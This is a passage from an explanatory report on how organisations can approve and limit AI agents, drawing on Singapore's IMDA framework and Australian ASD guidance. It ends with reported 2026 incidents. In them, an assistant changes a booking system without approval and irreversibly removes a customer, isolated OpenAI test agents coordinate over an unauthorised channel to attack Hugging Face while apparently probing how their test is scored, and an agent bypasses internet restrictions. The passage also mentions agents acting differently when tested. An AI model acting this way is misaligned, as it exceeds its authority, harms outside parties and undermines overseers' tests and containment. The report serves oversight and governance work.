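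Adding agents can also raise the risk, because it adds links between them. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which an organisation keeps creating agents without central management and ends up with different generations of agents that don't communicate well. If the manufacturer kept a register of its agents, it would at least know when a fifth had been added.

Some changes happen gradually, so no single event prompts a review. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments. Nobody decided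 to depend on the agent so heavily, so a list of review triggers would have missed the change, but a review at fixed intervals might have caught it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is sensible if a human must still decide whether to restore them, because a false alarm may delay an order for a day, while a wrong decision to expand could cost $400,000. The firm also needs a fallback, and an old model version can serve as one only if the vendor still offers it.

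### Approving an agent whose tasks nobody can list

The four supply-chain agents have fixed jobs. Suppose the manufacturer also wants a general assistant that deals with whatever comes up, from a late truck to a supplier's bankruptcy. Reid and colleagues write in their 2026 report that conventional risk management requires each new activity to be assessed before deployment, with its scope fully listed. Nobody can write such a list for this assistant. Reid and colleagues describe three responses but treat the problem as unsolved.

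**Narrowing the scope** is the usual response. The firm could limit the assistant to late trucks and give it a fixed procedure. An assessor can approve that, but staff would still have to handle unusual problems such as the bankruptcy, which were the reason the firm wanted a general assistant.

The firm could instead leave the tasks open and limit what the assistant can do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its *autonomy*, the degree to which it decides how to pursue a goal. An assessor can often list an agent's permissions even if they can't list its tasks. If the assistant can spend at most $4,000 a week, it can't waste more than $208,000 a year on purchases, whatever it is working on. That is within the directors' loss limit, although other agents' losses count towards it too.

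This works less well for harm with no natural cap, such as the damage from a rude email to an important supplier. It also fails for agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would. IMDA notes that these agents can take any action a person could take there, so their list of permissions would have a single entry covering all of those actions.

Limiting only an agent's task can leave it far too much freedom. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant whose user wanted to reserve gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval, reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't reverse the removal. An assessor would probably have considered the task harmless, but would have learned more by asking what the assistant could change in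 the booking system.

**Approving each plan** means deciding on the agent's work rather than on the agent itself. The assistant writes down how it intends to deal with the bankruptcy, and someone approves the plan before the work starts. The reviewer can then consider a specific activity, as in a conventional assessment.

But an LLM agent revises its plan as it works. If it needs new approval after every revision, it will spend much of its time waiting, and if it doesn't, it may end up doing something that nobody approved. Reviewers can also become overloaded, since 40 plans a day at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours. Two plans can each look sensible but conflict, like the inventory and pricing decisions for the game consoles, so the reviewer has to see them together.

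The payments company Ant International has a version of this that avoids some of the waiting. According to IMDA's case study, a user describes a goal in plain language, and software proposes a step-by-step procedure. Once the user confirms the procedure, the software turns it into code that can run repeatedly. This saves effort on recurring tasks, but it is less useful for events that may happen only once, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

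ASD suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. That would reduce the queue, but the second agent should use a different model from the first.

**Treating the agent as an apprentice** means giving it small tasks first and more responsibility as its record improves. The IT company Dayos does something like this with its own support requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, but Dayos says it will reconsider some of these as safeguards improve.

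Trust here is granted for each type of action rather than for the agent as a whole. That seems right, because a thousand successful password resets are almost no evidence of how well the agent would handle security changes. One weakness is that the agent itself judges how urgent and complex a request is. If it mistakes a security change for a routine request, the tiers protect the company only if separate software denies the agent permission to make the change.

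Agents differ from apprentices in other ways too. If a vendor updates the model, the agent's earlier record may no longer show how it will behave. If the firm gives ten copies of an agent more autonomy, all ten will have the same weaknesses. ASD also warns that agents may behave differently when somebody is testing them, so a good record under supervision may not predict how they behave unsupervised.

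The main objection to this approach is that, as Reid and colleagues point out, an AI system can't be sanctioned or made to answer for its actions, so its position isn't equivalent to an employee's. An apprentice who has been careful for a year has reasons to stay careful, such as keeping the job. The firm can't rely on such reasons with an agent, so it has to base its trust on tests, permissions and monitoring.

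Accountability also means somebody explains what went wrong and puts it right. An agent's named owner can do this on its behalf, and ASD tells organisations to assign legal accountability and ownership of the risk. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that IMDA's framework is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The named owner needs the authority to stop the agent and enough time to understand its work; otherwise she will just take the blame.

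Given this objection, an organisation can still build trust gradually, but it can't treat a good record as a substitute for limits. The manufacturer could start its assistant with a low spending cap, require approval of any plan that would exceed it, and raise the cap for particular types of purchase as evidence accumulates. After a model update, the cap would return to its starting level until the assistant had passed the tests again.

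### Advice from Singapore and Australia

A minister announced the first version of IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May version takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies. ASD published its guidance the same month with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

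The two documents agree on most of the method, and both recommend gradual rollouts, tight permissions, continuous monitoring and human approval for important steps. They differ on how widely organisations should use these systems. ASD and its partners say organisations should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. IMDA asks organisations to weigh the risks against the benefits, and accepts that some uses won't be suitable.

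One of IMDA's examples shows how large the difference can be. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. IMDA calls the process high-stakes because it involves personal data and payments. Before each run, the human resources director caps the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details. Under ASD's advice, a company would probably leave payroll to people and ordinary software, unless it assessed the risk with these controls already in place.

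ASD's advice suggests that the manufacturer's procurement agent should draft orders and a human buyer should place them. IMDA's advice would let the agent place orders itself up to a set value. The pilot's results support the stricter advice for now, because the number of events a year could still be well above the directors' ceiling. A firm with better evidence, or with orders it could easily cancel, would have a good argument for following IMDA's advice.

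The difference partly reflects who wrote the advice. The security agencies were writing for critical infrastructure and defence as well as ordinary businesses. IMDA worked with companies that build or use agents. Those companies supplied many of the case studies, so the case studies probably leave out failed deployments.

ASD may also intend its limit to low-risk tasks as a starting point. The same guidance recommends requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations kept to low-risk tasks. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports later advice that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. However, ASD gives no failure rate at which organisations could move beyond low-risk tasks.

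### When isolated agents were in contact

Testing in stages is safe only if the early stages are contained. In July 2026, containment failed at OpenAI while it was testing agents' cybersecurity skills, although OpenAI governed all the agents and each was supposed to work in isolation.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

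The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Singular governance gave OpenAI the power to stop every agent, but OpenAI couldn't use that power until it knew what the agents were doing.

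The contact between agents also changed what OpenAI's test measured. OpenAI had set up many tests of single agents, but once the agents could affect one another, their results were no longer independent. The 1,200 runs therefore provided less evidence than 1,200 independent runs would have. The manufacturer could make a smaller version of this mistake if its 50 fault-injection runs shared a folder and one procurement agent read another's notes. The engineers can check for this by putting a harmless, distinctive file in one run and searching for it in the others.

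OpenAI then moved back a stage, forward again and back once more. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations.

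On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, agents had again reached systems outside their tests or training.

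Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The stage worked as intended, since the company found the problem before the public had the model.

OpenAI says it will resume training when it is confident that it has additional safeguards in place. It has not published a threshold that would let outsiders judge whether that confidence is justified. Earlier in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded outside evaluators, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). If these evaluators can see the test results before each decision, they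 could object to a restart that the evidence doesn't support.
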